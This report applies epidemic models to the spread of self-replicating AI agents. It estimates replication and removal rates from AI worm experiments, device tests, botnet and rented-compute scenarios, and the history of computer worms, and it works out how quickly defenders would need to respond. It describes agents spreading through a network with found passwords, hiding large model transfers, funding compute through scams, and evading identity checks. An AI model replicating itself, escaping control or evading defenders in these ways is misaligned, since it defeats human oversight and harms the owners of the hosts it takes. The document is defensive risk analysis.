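One run, which the researchers left out of the averages, shows how much a single discovery can change λ. They had accidentally included the network's management passwords with the worm. An agent found the passwords and shared them with the rest, and the number of copies rose sharply. At 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one they had overlooked. That copy still had the passwords and started a second wave. Its λ was much higher than that of the founder, which had also been a single copy, because it had inherited what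 the whole population had learned over the previous few days.

The study comes closer than any other to measuring λ as a whole, but R can't be calculated from it. The machines had no antivirus software or active defense, and nobody removed units during the normal runs. With a removal rate of zero, a line cannot die out and R has no upper limit. All 15 runs took hold, but this doesn't show how often a worm would take hold against defenders.

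### Estimating λ from the worm's spread

Guan and colleagues do not calculate λ, so the estimates here are new ones based on their published averages. They report that reaching half the network took about five days. If half the network means 16.5 machines with running copies, the number of units, including the founder, grew from 1 to 17.5 in five days and to 21.4 by the end of the week.

Steady exponential growth over the first five days would imply a λ of ln(17.5)/5, or 0.57 a day. But the researchers describe the early growth as linear. On a straight line, an average of 9.25 units were running during those five days, which makes about 46 unit-days (one unit running for one day). Dividing the 16.5 new units by 46 unit-days gives a λ of 0.36. The same division for other periods gives lower values:

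| Method and period | λ per day | Doubling time at that rate, with no removals | Average lifetime at which R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth, days 1–5 | 0.57 | 1.2 days | 1.7 days |
| New units per unit-day, days 1–5 | 0.36 | 1.9 days | 2.8 days |
| New units per unit-day, whole week | 0.24 | 2.9 days | 4.2 days |
| New units per unit-day, days 6–7 | 0.10 | 6.9 days | 10 days |

A reasonable estimate for this network while vulnerable machines were plentiful is 0.2 to 0.6 new units per unit per day. The figure for the last two days mostly reflects a shortage of easy targets. For defenders, a λ of 0.36 means that units would have to survive an average of 2.8 days to replace themselves (last column).

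The founder may have replicated faster than any of these averages. If growth was linear from the first hour, a handful of units added about 3.3 copies per day, as many as 17 units did on day five. Premise 3 of the threshold argument, that the average number of successors does not depend on how many units there are, would then have failed almost immediately. Later copies may have slowed because they had to wait for the pool of graphics cards, which could handle only about ten requests at once for each run. Waiting can't explain a slowdown among the first few copies, which had plenty of capacity. Perhaps they took the easiest machines first.

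The averages also give rough values for the parts of λ. About 39% of attempts ended in a running copy (0.44 × 0.88), so 20.4 copies required around 53 attempts. The units ran for about 85 unit-days over the week, so each made 0.6 attempts a day, or one every 39 hours, and m was 1 because each success added one machine. These agents succeeded slightly more often per attempt than Qwen3.6-27B did in Palisade's test, but their λ was low because each attempt took so long. Guan and colleagues report that each target required hundreds of calls to the language model, and they expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten the process. λ could therefore rise severalfold even if the model became no more skilled.

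Outside the laboratory, λ could be lower than this range, because every machine in the test network had a flaw and could reach every other machine. If only one machine in twenty were vulnerable and the agents spent as long on each of the other nineteen, λ would fall to between 0.01 and 0.03. λ could also be higher, because the model was already old by the standards of 2026 and a network of 33 machines runs out of targets within days.

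### Anthropic's test on small devices

Hardware that can run the worm's model is expensive and fairly rare. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether much smaller models could spread across cheap household devices. They expect such a replicator to be hard to shut down but slow, with a doubling time of days.

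The main test used eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. A worm planted on one of them had to reach the others and install a working model on each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model to complete every step. Smaller models managed many of the steps but couldn't carry them out in sequence.

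Zhou and Freeman also tested the installation step separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Installation is one of the harder steps to automate with ordinary malware because each type of device fails in its own way.

The software company executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that access to the target machines had been "deliberately left unauthenticated". Who launched the founder does not affect λ. The value of a does depend on the orders, because an AI without them might make no attempts. The open access inflates p, possibly by a lot. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this last problem. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that they treat their results as an upper bound and write that "We don't yet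 have a full rogue replicator".

A more damaging criticism, as summarized in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), is that the controlling model ran elsewhere. A Chinese-language account, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), states that GLM-5.2 was spreading a separate model with 8 billion parameters, so the models arriving on the devices were not the one carrying out the steps. If GLM-5.2 had been switched off, the small models would have had to continue alone, and models of that size failed to complete the chain. Under a strict count of units, m in this experiment was close to zero, even though the agents reached nearly every machine. The experiment mainly measured whether a capable model could carry out the steps in sequence, which is part of p. Nobody was removing copies here either, so R cannot be calculated.

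Zhou and Freeman project that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's performance on the simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The same model would then do the work and arrive on the new host, which could raise m from near zero to near 1. But the test uses machines that anyone could enter, so the projection provides little evidence about p on hosts with even basic protection.

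The projection could also be too cautious. In June, Guan and colleagues got a model that fits on one graphics card to replicate through several generations, months before Zhou and Freeman found that small models couldn't link the steps. Guan and colleagues credit the software around the model, which gave it relevant information at each stage and handled routine parts of the installation. Better software of this kind could raise p for small models even if the models themselves don't improve. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the graphics card has 80 gigabytes of memory and the cheap devices have about 4.

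One finding from the Anthropic work undermines the branching process's assumption that every generation has the same chances. When small models left notes for later copies, their success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan. If the other parts of λ stayed the same, λ could nearly double without any change to the model. A value measured on the first generation would then be too low for later ones. An AI's R could start at 0.7 and pass 1 after a few generations, if its line lasted that long.

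The expected doubling time of days is close to the Toronto worm estimate, since doubling every three days with no removals corresponds to a λ of 0.23. The agreement is weak evidence, because the worm ran on data-center hardware. In the TV-box demonstration that accompanied Anthropic's test, a model split across 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 34,000 a day. If one attempt took 300 calls to the model at 500 tokens each, even an AI that always succeeded would need about four and a half days for each new unit.

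### Model size and network traffic

Some security experts doubt that AI models can spread like worms at all, because the models are so large. A full model can require hundreds of gigabytes, far more than an ordinary worm, and transferring that much data would look suspicious to anyone monitoring the network. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports this objection to Palisade's results.

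A large model's upload time also lowers λ. Qwen3.5-122B takes up 244 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and uploading it at ten megabits per second would take more than two days. If a unit otherwise produces a new one every 4.2 days, as in the worm study's weekly average, and can do nothing else during the upload, its λ would fall from 0.24 to about 0.16. On a gigabit connection, λ would hardly change.

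This objection is much weaker for small models. Qwen3.6-27B, which did better than its larger relative in Palisade's test, takes up 54 gigabytes at the same precision and would take 12 hours to upload on the slow line. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter is about 4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a long high-definition film, and would upload in less than an hour on the same line. Few administrators would notice a transfer that size by its size alone. The copies in the main worm runs didn't carry a model.

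Smaller models make more mistakes. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters, stored in a 768-megabyte file, on a cheap home computer that controls the lights. It wrote faster than Saxton could read and passed six of eight simple checks, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of devices. An agent that acts on things that don't exist will waste many of its attempts. For now, an AI small enough to move unnoticed has a much lower p, though Qwen3.6-27B shows that the gap is shrinking.

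The traffic objection applies to more than the weights. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, and it left recognizable patterns as it contacted one machine after another. A defender could watch for those patterns no matter how small the model is. Such activity does little to slow replication, but it can help somebody find the unit and shut it down sooner.

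## Available hosts, or where an AI could run

Once the Toronto worm had taken half its network, each copy made new copies at less than a third of the earlier rate. A replication rate measured while targets are plentiful is therefore a poor guide to how large a population can get. The limit depends on how many hosts exist, how many the AI already occupies and how quickly new hosts appear.

### The susceptible pool

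An AI's susceptible pool is the set of machines that its units can reach, enter and use to run the model. A powerful hospital server with no outside connection isn't in the pool, and neither is an unprotected smart plug with almost no memory.

Suppose 10% of the machines on a network can be broken into and 10% can run the model. If the two were unrelated, 1% of machines would meet both conditions. But the easiest machines to break into are often cheap devices, and owners of expensive graphics cards have more reason to protect them, so the real overlap is probably smaller.

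The pool of available hosts also shrinks as models get larger. A model with 26 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 13 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At the same compression, a model that size would need at least 32 data-center cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and few places outside large data centers have that many linked together. An expert quoted by Live Science considers self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos "not currently feasible" because of the resources it would need.

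### Crowding and the ceiling

If units pick targets from the pool at random, fewer attempts land on a free host as the population grows, and R falls in proportion:

R now = R at the start × (free hosts ÷ all hosts in the pool)

If an AI starts with an R of 2, its R falls to 1 once it occupies half the pool of hosts, and additions then only match losses. The population follows an S-shaped curve, growing almost exponentially at first and leveling off as it nears that limit.

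The height of the ceiling depends on whether units can retake a host after a cleanup, as in the SIS model, or defenders also close the way in, as in the SIR model. The standard formulas give these shares for an outbreak that takes hold from a small start in a large pool:

| R at the start | Long-run share in use if units can retake cleaned hosts | Share ever in use if cleaned hosts stay closed | Peak share in use if cleaned hosts stay closed |
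|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 37% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 15% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 48% |

With an R of 1.25, changing the stolen password as well as deleting the software would keep the population to about a tenth of what it would otherwise be, but with an R of 5 the AI still reaches almost every host at some point.

The worm's slowdown allows a rough check of the formula. The worm occupied an average of about 8 of the 33 machines during the first five days and about 18 during the last two. If all 33 had been in the pool, λ should have fallen by about 40%, but it fell by about 70%. A pool of about 22 machines would explain this drop, and by the end of the week the worm had gained administrator access to an average of 23. A pool that size would mean that about a third of the machines were unavailable to the worm, even though every machine had a planted flaw. The estimate rests on only two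 averages, however, and waiting for graphics cards could have caused part of the slowdown.

### Household devices

Cheap household devices would make the pool of hosts far larger if they could run a capable model. Zhou and Freeman's installation test covered nine types of hardware, from the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia circuit board, to Macs and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B did the installing. According to 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), it left a different model running, Llama 3.1-8B. The two are close in size, so hardware that runs one can probably run the other.

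TV boxes are much weaker. Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, for about $55 apiece and split Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model across them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, so a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes. Extra boxes wouldn't speed it up much because, as 差评 explains, each box can start only after the one before it finishes.

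A unit spread over 15 boxes is also fragile. If each box has a 1% chance per day of being unplugged or cleaned, the unit loses at least one box on 14% of days. Unless it can replace lost boxes, it lasts about a week on average, compared with 100 days for a single box.

爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours for one installation at the speed of the TV boxes. The article also calculates that the Kimwolf botnet, which had more than 2 million devices at its peak, could run about 133,000 copies of a model at 15 boxes per copy. The devices' combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100s, the Nvidia cards common in AI data centers. A large data center has tens of thousands of these cards.

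The maximum is therefore a large number of units with very little computing power. Removing every copy from 133,000 slow units in people's living rooms would be a serious problem for defenders, but those units would be of little use for work that needs a lot of computing, such as training a better model.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *Google leads takedown of massive XCPE malware botnet*, reports on a pool of this size, a network of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. By the same arithmetic, it could run about 87,000 copies with the combined power of 26 H100s. Google claims that somebody deliberately set the boxes up for criminal access, so they would have been open to entry before anyone plugged them in. An AI would have to either share such boxes with the criminals who control them or take control itself.

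For now, few if any household devices count as available hosts for an AI that carries its own model, because the models that fit on them can't yet complete the replication test. Zhou and Freeman project that such models will be able to by the end of 2026. According to 爱范儿, this projection assumes that small models keep gaining 13.7 points a year on an index that combines many benchmarks.

### Two kinds of host

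Weak devices are more useful to an AI when machines with graphics cards (GPUs) run the model for them, as in the Toronto worm's design. The population then contains two types of unit, weak devices and GPU machines, which produce different numbers of successors, and R has to combine both numbers.

Here is an invented example. The table gives the average number of new units that each type sets up before its removal:

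| New units on | From one GPU unit | From one ordinary unit |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hosts | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary hosts | 2 | 0.8 |

A single GPU unit sets up 2.3 units. Those set up 2.49, which in turn set up 2.65. Once the mix of types settles down, the population grows by the same factor, R, every generation. R is the largest eigenvalue of the table, which is the larger solution of R² − 1.1R + 0.04 = 0. It is about 1.06, so the population is only just supercritical.

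Testing only one type of unit would be misleading. Someone who tested only a GPU unit would count 2.3 successors and expect explosive growth, while someone who tested only an ordinary unit would count 0.9 and expect the AI to die out.

If defenders halve the number of new GPU units, so that each GPU unit sets up 0.15 of them on average and each ordinary unit 0.05, R falls to about 0.93 and the population eventually dies out. Halving the number of new ordinary units would lower R further, to 0.67, but defenders would have to stop 7.6 times as many units, because there are 7.6 ordinary units for every GPU unit. If they stopped only as many ordinary units as in the GPU case, R would be 1.01 and the population would keep growing. In this example, protecting a GPU host lowers R more than protecting an ordinary host, and preventing one new unit in 17 is enough to end the spread if the prevented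 units are all GPU units.

The calculation treats units as independent, but ordinary copies of the worm depend on GPU hosts. Losing those hosts would therefore do more damage than the table implies.

### Exploits and new ways in

Breaking into a machine often takes an exploit, a technique that turns a software flaw into access. Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organization GovAI, that a shortage of "elite exploits" is the main obstacle to highly destructive worms. An elite exploit works against widely used software, gives the intruder extensive control and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. A single one can make every unpatched machine that runs the software an available host at once.

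Halstead and Righetti's most persuasive evidence comes from 2017. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti consider plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. If the other parts of a worm had been as hard to build as the exploits, the attacks would probably have taken much longer to appear.

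Halstead and Righetti also asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each survey round, when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. The median expert answered 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. Both groups answered before the release of Mythos, which is much better at writing exploits than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now think the dates look conservative. They find it hard to rule out that an open Mythos-level model without safeguards would already meet this threshold.

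The shortage of elite exploits limits how many machines an AI could enter quickly, but it is weaker evidence of a limit on how many it could enter eventually. The Toronto worm worked out a separate attack for each machine. This was slow, but fixing any single flaw would not have stopped the worm.

The crowding formula also assumes a fixed pool of machines, which doesn't hold for an AI of this kind. The pool grows when somebody publishes a new flaw and shrinks as owners install the patch. Suppose one new flaw a week opens 1,000 machines, and owners take 30 days on average to patch. An AI that can use each flaw as soon as it becomes public always has a pool of about 4,300 machines. If it can use only the flaws known at its release, it starts with the same pool, but only about 200 of those machines are still open after 90 days.

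The 4,300 figure fits the Toronto worm better because the worm could exploit newly published flaws. Owners are also often slow to install patches. Guan and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya had been available for months before either worm spread.

Repeated attempts, like those the worm's copies made on machines that had resisted, can enlarge the pool of available hosts even without new flaws. If each attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, five attempts per machine would put a running copy on 92% of machines. The real gain is probably smaller, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways. With an estimated 53 attempts in a week, the machines that stayed free had at most two or three failed attempts each, on average. That is too few to show that they would have kept resisting, so the apparent pool of 22 may have been only the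 easier part of a larger one.

### Rented computing

An AI with money can rent servers instead of breaking into them, and rented servers behave more like a renewable resource than like susceptible hosts. A person who recovers from measles can't catch it again, but a cloud company that closes one customer's account can rent the same machine to the next customer. If demand rises, the industry builds more machines. The AI's units would also be a tiny share of all customers, so the number of servers they already occupy would hardly affect R. R would depend instead on whether a unit earns enough to pay for its own server and another unit's.

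Suppose a unit earns e dollars a day and pays c dollars a day in rent, and setting up a new unit costs F dollars. If it spends its whole surplus on new units, then λ = (e − c)/F and

R = (e − c)/(F × μ)

For example, a unit that earns $100 a day and rents one H100 at an assumed $3 an hour, or $72 a day, has a daily surplus of $28. If a new unit costs $280 to set up, including a false identity, and units last 20 days on average, R is 28 × 20 / 280, or 2. If the rent rises by a fifth, the surplus falls to $13.60 and R falls to 0.97. The population then shrinks, even though the AI is as capable as before and defenders have found no units.

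This kind of population also has a maximum size, because units eventually compete for the same customers or victims. If the units can earn $1 million a day in total, each unit's share falls to $86 once there are about 11,600 of them. At that income R is 1 and growth stops, however many servers are for rent.

Chip rents may well rise. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an H100 should rent for over $250,000 a year if it could run the equivalent of a human software engineer. At $3 an hour, it rents for about $26,000 a year. If rents climbed that far, a legitimate company could pay them out of the AI's earnings. An uncontrolled AI doing the same work would also have to pay to hide and to replace closed accounts, so the company could outbid it. Honest work might then not support a population of uncontrolled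 AIs, which would leave fraud and theft. The argument depends on rents catching up with earnings, which a shortage of customers or a glut of chips could prevent.

An AI population that rents servers with stolen money loses them when the money runs out, unless it has found another source of income. At $3 an hour for each H100, $10 million rents about 380 of them for a year.

### Stolen access to hosted models

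An agent like OpenClaw can run on almost any small server because it can use a model on an AI company's computers. The scarce resource is access to the model. If a stolen account allows $1,000 of use a day and each agent uses $20 a day, the account can support 50 agents. All 50 stop if the account's owner notices the bill and cancels the account.

The ceiling therefore depends on how many accounts the AI can steal and how much it can use each one before someone reacts. It may be high for a few days and then fall sharply, since one company can see the traffic from many stolen accounts and close them all at once. An AI that can switch to an open model avoids this risk but needs a host with suitable hardware, or someone who rents one out.

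New kinds of hosting could also make it easier for an agent to keep its server, though not its access to a hosted model. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses Moltbunker, a project that would let agents run on systems outside any person's direct control. The post describes Moltbunker as probably a cryptocurrency scam, but says a working equivalent could plausibly appear within about a year.

### Estimates of the ceiling

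METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a "rogue replication" threat model in November 2024. METR saw no decisive barrier to uncontrolled agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or millions of people. In one example, agents that captured 5% of the market for business email scams would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR assumed that the agents could buy computing power with this money by hiding behind shell companies or buying ordinary gaming graphics cards, and that authorities would struggle to find many small, hidden clusters.

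At $3 an hour, $200 million a year would rent about 7,600 H100s. Together they have 190 times the computing power of the 2 million TV boxes, so income could raise the limit on computing power far more than household devices could. That many cards would easily cover the lower end of METR's range. To reach a million human equivalents, each card would have to do the work of about 130 people, or the agents would need much more money.

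The *Rogue Replication Timeline* puts numbers on the same idea in story form. It branches off from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, and imagines about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year. Several assumptions drive the growth:

- A developer openly releases a model that can replicate, and people deliberately launch copies with starting money.
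- About 70% of the copies concentrate on earning money and spend most of it on more computing.
- Governments can't remove them all without shutting down most data centers, which would cost too much.
- Cloud companies introduce strict identity checks, but many of the AIs get around them through hacking, false identities or human helpers.

If each of the 100,000 AIs needed its own H100, their rent would come to about $2.6 billion a year, or $72 a day each. Sharing cards between several copies would lower that. Earning $72 a day doesn't seem hard for a capable AI, but it is less certain that 100,000 of them could all find paying work or victims at once. The date has now passed without any public report of a population close to that size.

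The later figures rise quickly and then slow down, much like an S-shaped curve. In the story, though, the jump to a million happens because a stronger model leaks and replaces most of the original AIs, not because the original AIs fill their pool of available hosts. The stronger model can earn more and evade more checks, so a ceiling calculated for the original AIs would have been too low.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* covers Dario Amodei's warning of a botnet across the whole internet, which suggests a far higher limit still on the number of hosts. Most machines on the internet can't run a capable model by themselves, so a botnet that large would have to rely on a much smaller number of GPU hosts or on hosted models. The number of those it could keep using would limit its ability to reason.

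## Removal speed and the record of computer worms

An AI's population shrinks if its units disappear faster than they copy themselves, even when many hosts are available. A unit can stop running because somebody finds it and shuts it down, it runs out of money, or it loses access to something it needs, such as a stolen account. The removal rate, μ, is the sum of the daily chances of these events.

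Finding a unit and shutting it down are consecutive steps, so their times add. If a unit runs for an average of 20 days before anyone notices it, and shutting it down takes another four days, this route removes roughly one unit in 24 each day. If each unit also has a one-in-20 daily chance of running out of money and a one-in-30 daily chance of losing its account, μ is 1/24 + 1/20 + 1/30 = 0.125 per day, which gives an average lifetime of eight days.

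R is a unit's average lifetime divided by 1/λ, the average time it takes to make a copy. To push R below 1, defenders therefore have to make the average lifetime shorter than the average copying time. If λ is 0.25 per day and R is 2, a copy takes four days and the average lifetime is eight days, which defenders have to cut to less than four. With the other losses unchanged, they would have to find and shut down units in under six days instead of 24. Quicker shutdowns alone couldn't achieve that, because finding a unit takes 20 days.

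### Delay and limited capacity

With λ at 0.25 and a lifetime of eight days, the expected population doubles every 5.5 days. If defenders take 30 days to organize a response, they face about 43 times as many units as at the start.

A response team also has limited capacity. Suppose a team can clear at most 50 units a day and nothing else removes them. At 200 units, the AI adds 50 a day and the team only just keeps up. At 100 units, each lasts about two days and R is 0.5, while at 400 units, each lasts about eight days and R is 2. The population shrinks below 200 and grows above it, even though neither the AI nor the team has changed. Premise 3 of the threshold argument, that R does not depend on the number of units, fails here because the defenders' capacity is limited.

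If units also keep disappearing at the earlier rate of one in eight per day, the team can handle up to 400. Starting from five units, the average course depends on when the team begins work:

| Response starts | Units by then | Time to clear them all |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 61 | 1.3 days |
| Day 30 | 213 | 6 days |
| Day 34 | 351 | 17 days |
| Day 36 | 450 | Never |

Doubling the team's capacity to 100 a day would raise the limit to 800 units, but the population would take only 5.5 more days to reach that size. Starting a week earlier would therefore help more than doubling the team.

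### Cleaning a host and closing it

A cleaned host returns to the pool of vulnerable hosts, as in the SIS model, unless defenders also close the way in, which removes it from the pool, as in the SIR model. Defenders can also close hosts that the AI has never reached, which works like vaccination. Closing a share f of the pool reduces R to R × (1 − f), so defenders need to close more than 1 − 1/R of the pool to bring R below 1. This threshold is half the hosts if R is 2 and 80% if R is 5.

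The Code Red worm of 2001 existed only in a computer's memory, so restarting the computer removed it. But the flaw that let it in remained, and the computer could be reinfected as soon as it was back online. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) reports that many machines became infected while their owners were installing the patch. With 359,000 infected machines each trying about 11 random addresses a second, the worm would have tried any given address about every 18 minutes. Mirai, which took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016, also disappeared on a restart and could return if the owner kept the factory password.

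### Forecasting the early PC viruses

Computer viruses and worms can test whether epidemic models predict how software spreads. Kephart and White's 1991 model predicts that a successful virus will rise slowly and then level off where new infections balance cleanups. The Form virus roughly followed this pattern. According to White and colleagues, it first appeared in 1990, took more than a year to start rising significantly, climbed through 1992 and 1993, and leveled off by the end of 1994.

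The level itself is harder to explain. If any machine can infect any other, the share infected settles at 1 − 1/R, so a virus that levels off at 2% of machines has an R of about 1.02. Several unrelated viruses are unlikely to all have an R that close to 1. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* attributes the slow growth to people sharing software with only a few others. It suggests that well-protected companies had few infections because staff who found an infected machine also checked the machines around it, so a single detection could remove several infections.

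The rates also changed for reasons outside the model. Jerusalem, a virus that infects program files, was among the most common in 1990 but caused only five incidents at the companies IBM monitored in 1994. White and colleagues trace its decline to Microsoft Windows, which often wouldn't start on a machine infected with a file virus. Users had to repair the machine to get back to work, whether or not they knew it had a virus. Viruses that infected the startup area of a disk usually caused no such trouble. The IBM researchers predicted in 1994 that these would keep rising while file viruses kept falling, and by mid-1995 the prediction had come true. They based it on tests of viruses on Windows and could not have made it by fitting a curve to past infections.

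A mass cleanup in 1992 reduced virus incidents for only a few months before they rose again. News reports had warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on perhaps millions of computers on March 6, and people around the world checked their machines. They found many viruses, including about three times as many Stoned infections as Michelangelo infections. A cleanup that doesn't change λ or μ reduces the population only temporarily.

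### Code Red

The first version of Code Red appeared on July 12, 2001, and spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy try the same list of addresses in the same order. A version with random lists began spreading on July 19 and infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Both versions exploited the same flaw in the same population of machines, but a small edit to the code changed λ enormously, and nobody could have predicted that change from data on the first version's spread.

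Once the second version was spreading, simple models similar to the SIR model but without removal described its growth well. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that early growth was close to exponential, with a doubling time of 37 minutes.

The models did worse later in the day. An early analysis using the simple model concluded that the worm had infected almost every vulnerable server online by 19:00 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time). But scanning fell during the last hours before midnight, when the worm's code told it to stop, and a model without removal can't produce a fall. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, added two factors. Owners and internet providers remove infected machines and also patch machines that the worm has not reached. The worm's own traffic meanwhile clogs routers and slows it down. In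 the notation used here, their replication rate is

λ now = λ at the start × (share of machines still susceptible) × (1 − share infected)³

The cube controls how strongly congestion slows the worm. The number of infected machines starts to fall when λ drops below μ. This version matches the late decline and estimates that about 60% of vulnerable machines were infected by 19:00.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zou and colleagues chose the model's settings to fit data they already had. They also infer from the data that more than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected machines had stopped scanning before midnight, and take this as a sign of human countermeasures. Moore, Shannon and claffy, who collected the data, write that people patched, restarted or filtered only "a few" infected machines that day. Most of the machines that stopped did so in the last hour, and Moore and colleagues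 attribute this to the worm being programmed to stop.

People switching off their work computers at the end of the day could also explain part of the decline. When Code Red returned in August, active infections fell every afternoon and evening for this reason. The drop on July 19 began around 20:00 UTC, which was 4 p.m. in New York. Several causes can produce the same curve, so a model's good fit to the curve does not show which cause was responsible.

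The settings chosen by Zou and colleagues, taken at face value, imply that R started at 16. Defenders would have had to secure 94% of vulnerable machines to bring it below 1. In late July the share of patched machines rose by about 1.5% a day, and it was still only 32% when the worm restarted on August 1. It reached 64% only after that second outbreak, which infected about 275,000 machines on its first day.

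Infections were also hard to count. Over two weeks in August, two million internet addresses sent out the worm, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses, so one infected machine could appear under many addresses. Anyone who counted an AI's units by address could also count the same unit more than once, and might conclude that R was above 1 when the population was steady.

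### How fast defenders would have had to react

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten infection attempts per second from each infected machine. In one set of simulations, defenders noticed each infected machine after a fixed delay and blocked all traffic from it. This contained the worm if the delay was under 20 minutes.

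The rule about lifetimes gives the same answer. With 360,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, an infected machine making ten random attempts a second finds a vulnerable target about every 20 minutes. Blocking the machine before then keeps R below 1. The real worm doubled every 37 minutes, which corresponds to one new infection per infected machine every 53 minutes, so the actual time limit for blocking may have been longer.

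*Internet Quarantine* also states that any delay over 20 minutes would eventually let the worm infect every vulnerable machine, but this doesn't follow from its setup. A blocked machine can't infect others and doesn't become susceptible again, so the SIR model applies. With a delay of 25 minutes, R is about 1.25, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 37% of vulnerable machines. With a delay of two hours, R is 6 and the worm reaches nearly all of them, which agrees with the simulations.

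Defenders had far more time, up to two hours, if they could recognize the worm by its content, because identifying one copy let them block every copy. This works only if all copies look alike. Otherwise, defenders have to block machines one by one. The Toronto worm would probably be hard to filter this way, because it attacked each machine differently.

Small gaps in coverage also let worms spread. In the simulations, the 100 best-connected internet providers could block 99.7% of the routes between vulnerable machines. Even when they reacted in under a second, a worm making 100 attempts a second used the remaining 0.3% to infect at least 18% of machines within a day.

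The Slammer worm began spreading on January 25, 2003, and infected at least 75,000 machines, reaching more than 90% of those vulnerable within ten minutes. CAIDA (2003), an internet measurement group, estimated that each infected machine infected about seven others a minute early on. At that rate, the number of infected machines doubled about every six seconds. CAIDA gives the doubling time as 8.5 seconds, but that is the average time between infections by one machine. To contain the worm, defenders would have had to stop each infected machine within about nine seconds.

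Many sites began filtering Slammer's traffic within an hour. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found that the filters relieved congested networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. The simple growth model fitted the worm's spread extremely well at first but failed after about three minutes, when the worm ran out of network capacity.

AI replication has been much slower so far. At the Toronto worm's estimated λ of 0.2 to 0.6 a day, the population would shrink only if units lasted less than 1.7 to 5 days on average. People can sometimes respond that quickly. If λ were a hundred times higher, they would have only 24 to 72 minutes, and only automatic defenses could respond reliably.

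### Conficker and the infections nobody removed

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, shows how long infections can last when few owners notice them. Its spread on the first day followed an S-shaped curve. CAIDA saw the number of machines scanning for targets level off at 114,911 in a single hour on November 21. In 2010, well over 6 million computers were still infected, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*.

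Machines infected with Conficker contacted a changing set of web domains for new instructions. Microsoft, antivirus companies, domain registries and researchers worked together to register or block those domains before the worm's makers could use them. The Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010) describes this effort as very successful despite a few errors. The effort stopped the makers from updating the worm, but millions of machines remained infected.

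Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured how quickly Conficker infections disappeared after defenders took over the worm's control channel. Six years after the takeover, nearly a million machines were still infected, although the worm's makers had long since abandoned them. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by only 37% a year. Asghari and colleagues suggest that part of even this decline came from people buying new computers or upgrading their operating systems.

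At that rate, which is net of any new infections, an infection lasts about two years on average. An AI whose units lasted as long could sustain itself if each unit made one copy every two years. An active AI would probably be noticed sooner, because it would slow down the machine and send traffic. But if a unit ran on a TV box that still played videos normally, the owner might have little reason to act.

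If an AI relies on a hosted model, the model company has more power over it than the Conficker defenders had over that worm, because refusing the AI's requests stops the AI itself as well as cutting off outside control. An AI that carries its own model cannot be stopped this way. Guan and colleagues spread their worm's reasoning across infected machines, so removing any one machine would not have stopped it.

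### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Microsoft released a patch for the flaw Code Red exploited on June 26, 2001, more than three weeks before the main outbreak, and a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited about six months before that worm struck. After the Code Red outbreak, it took another 16 days to remove the flaw from most infected hosts, and thousands still had it six weeks later. The time needed to close a host to a worm is therefore the time to write a fix plus the time for the owner to install it.

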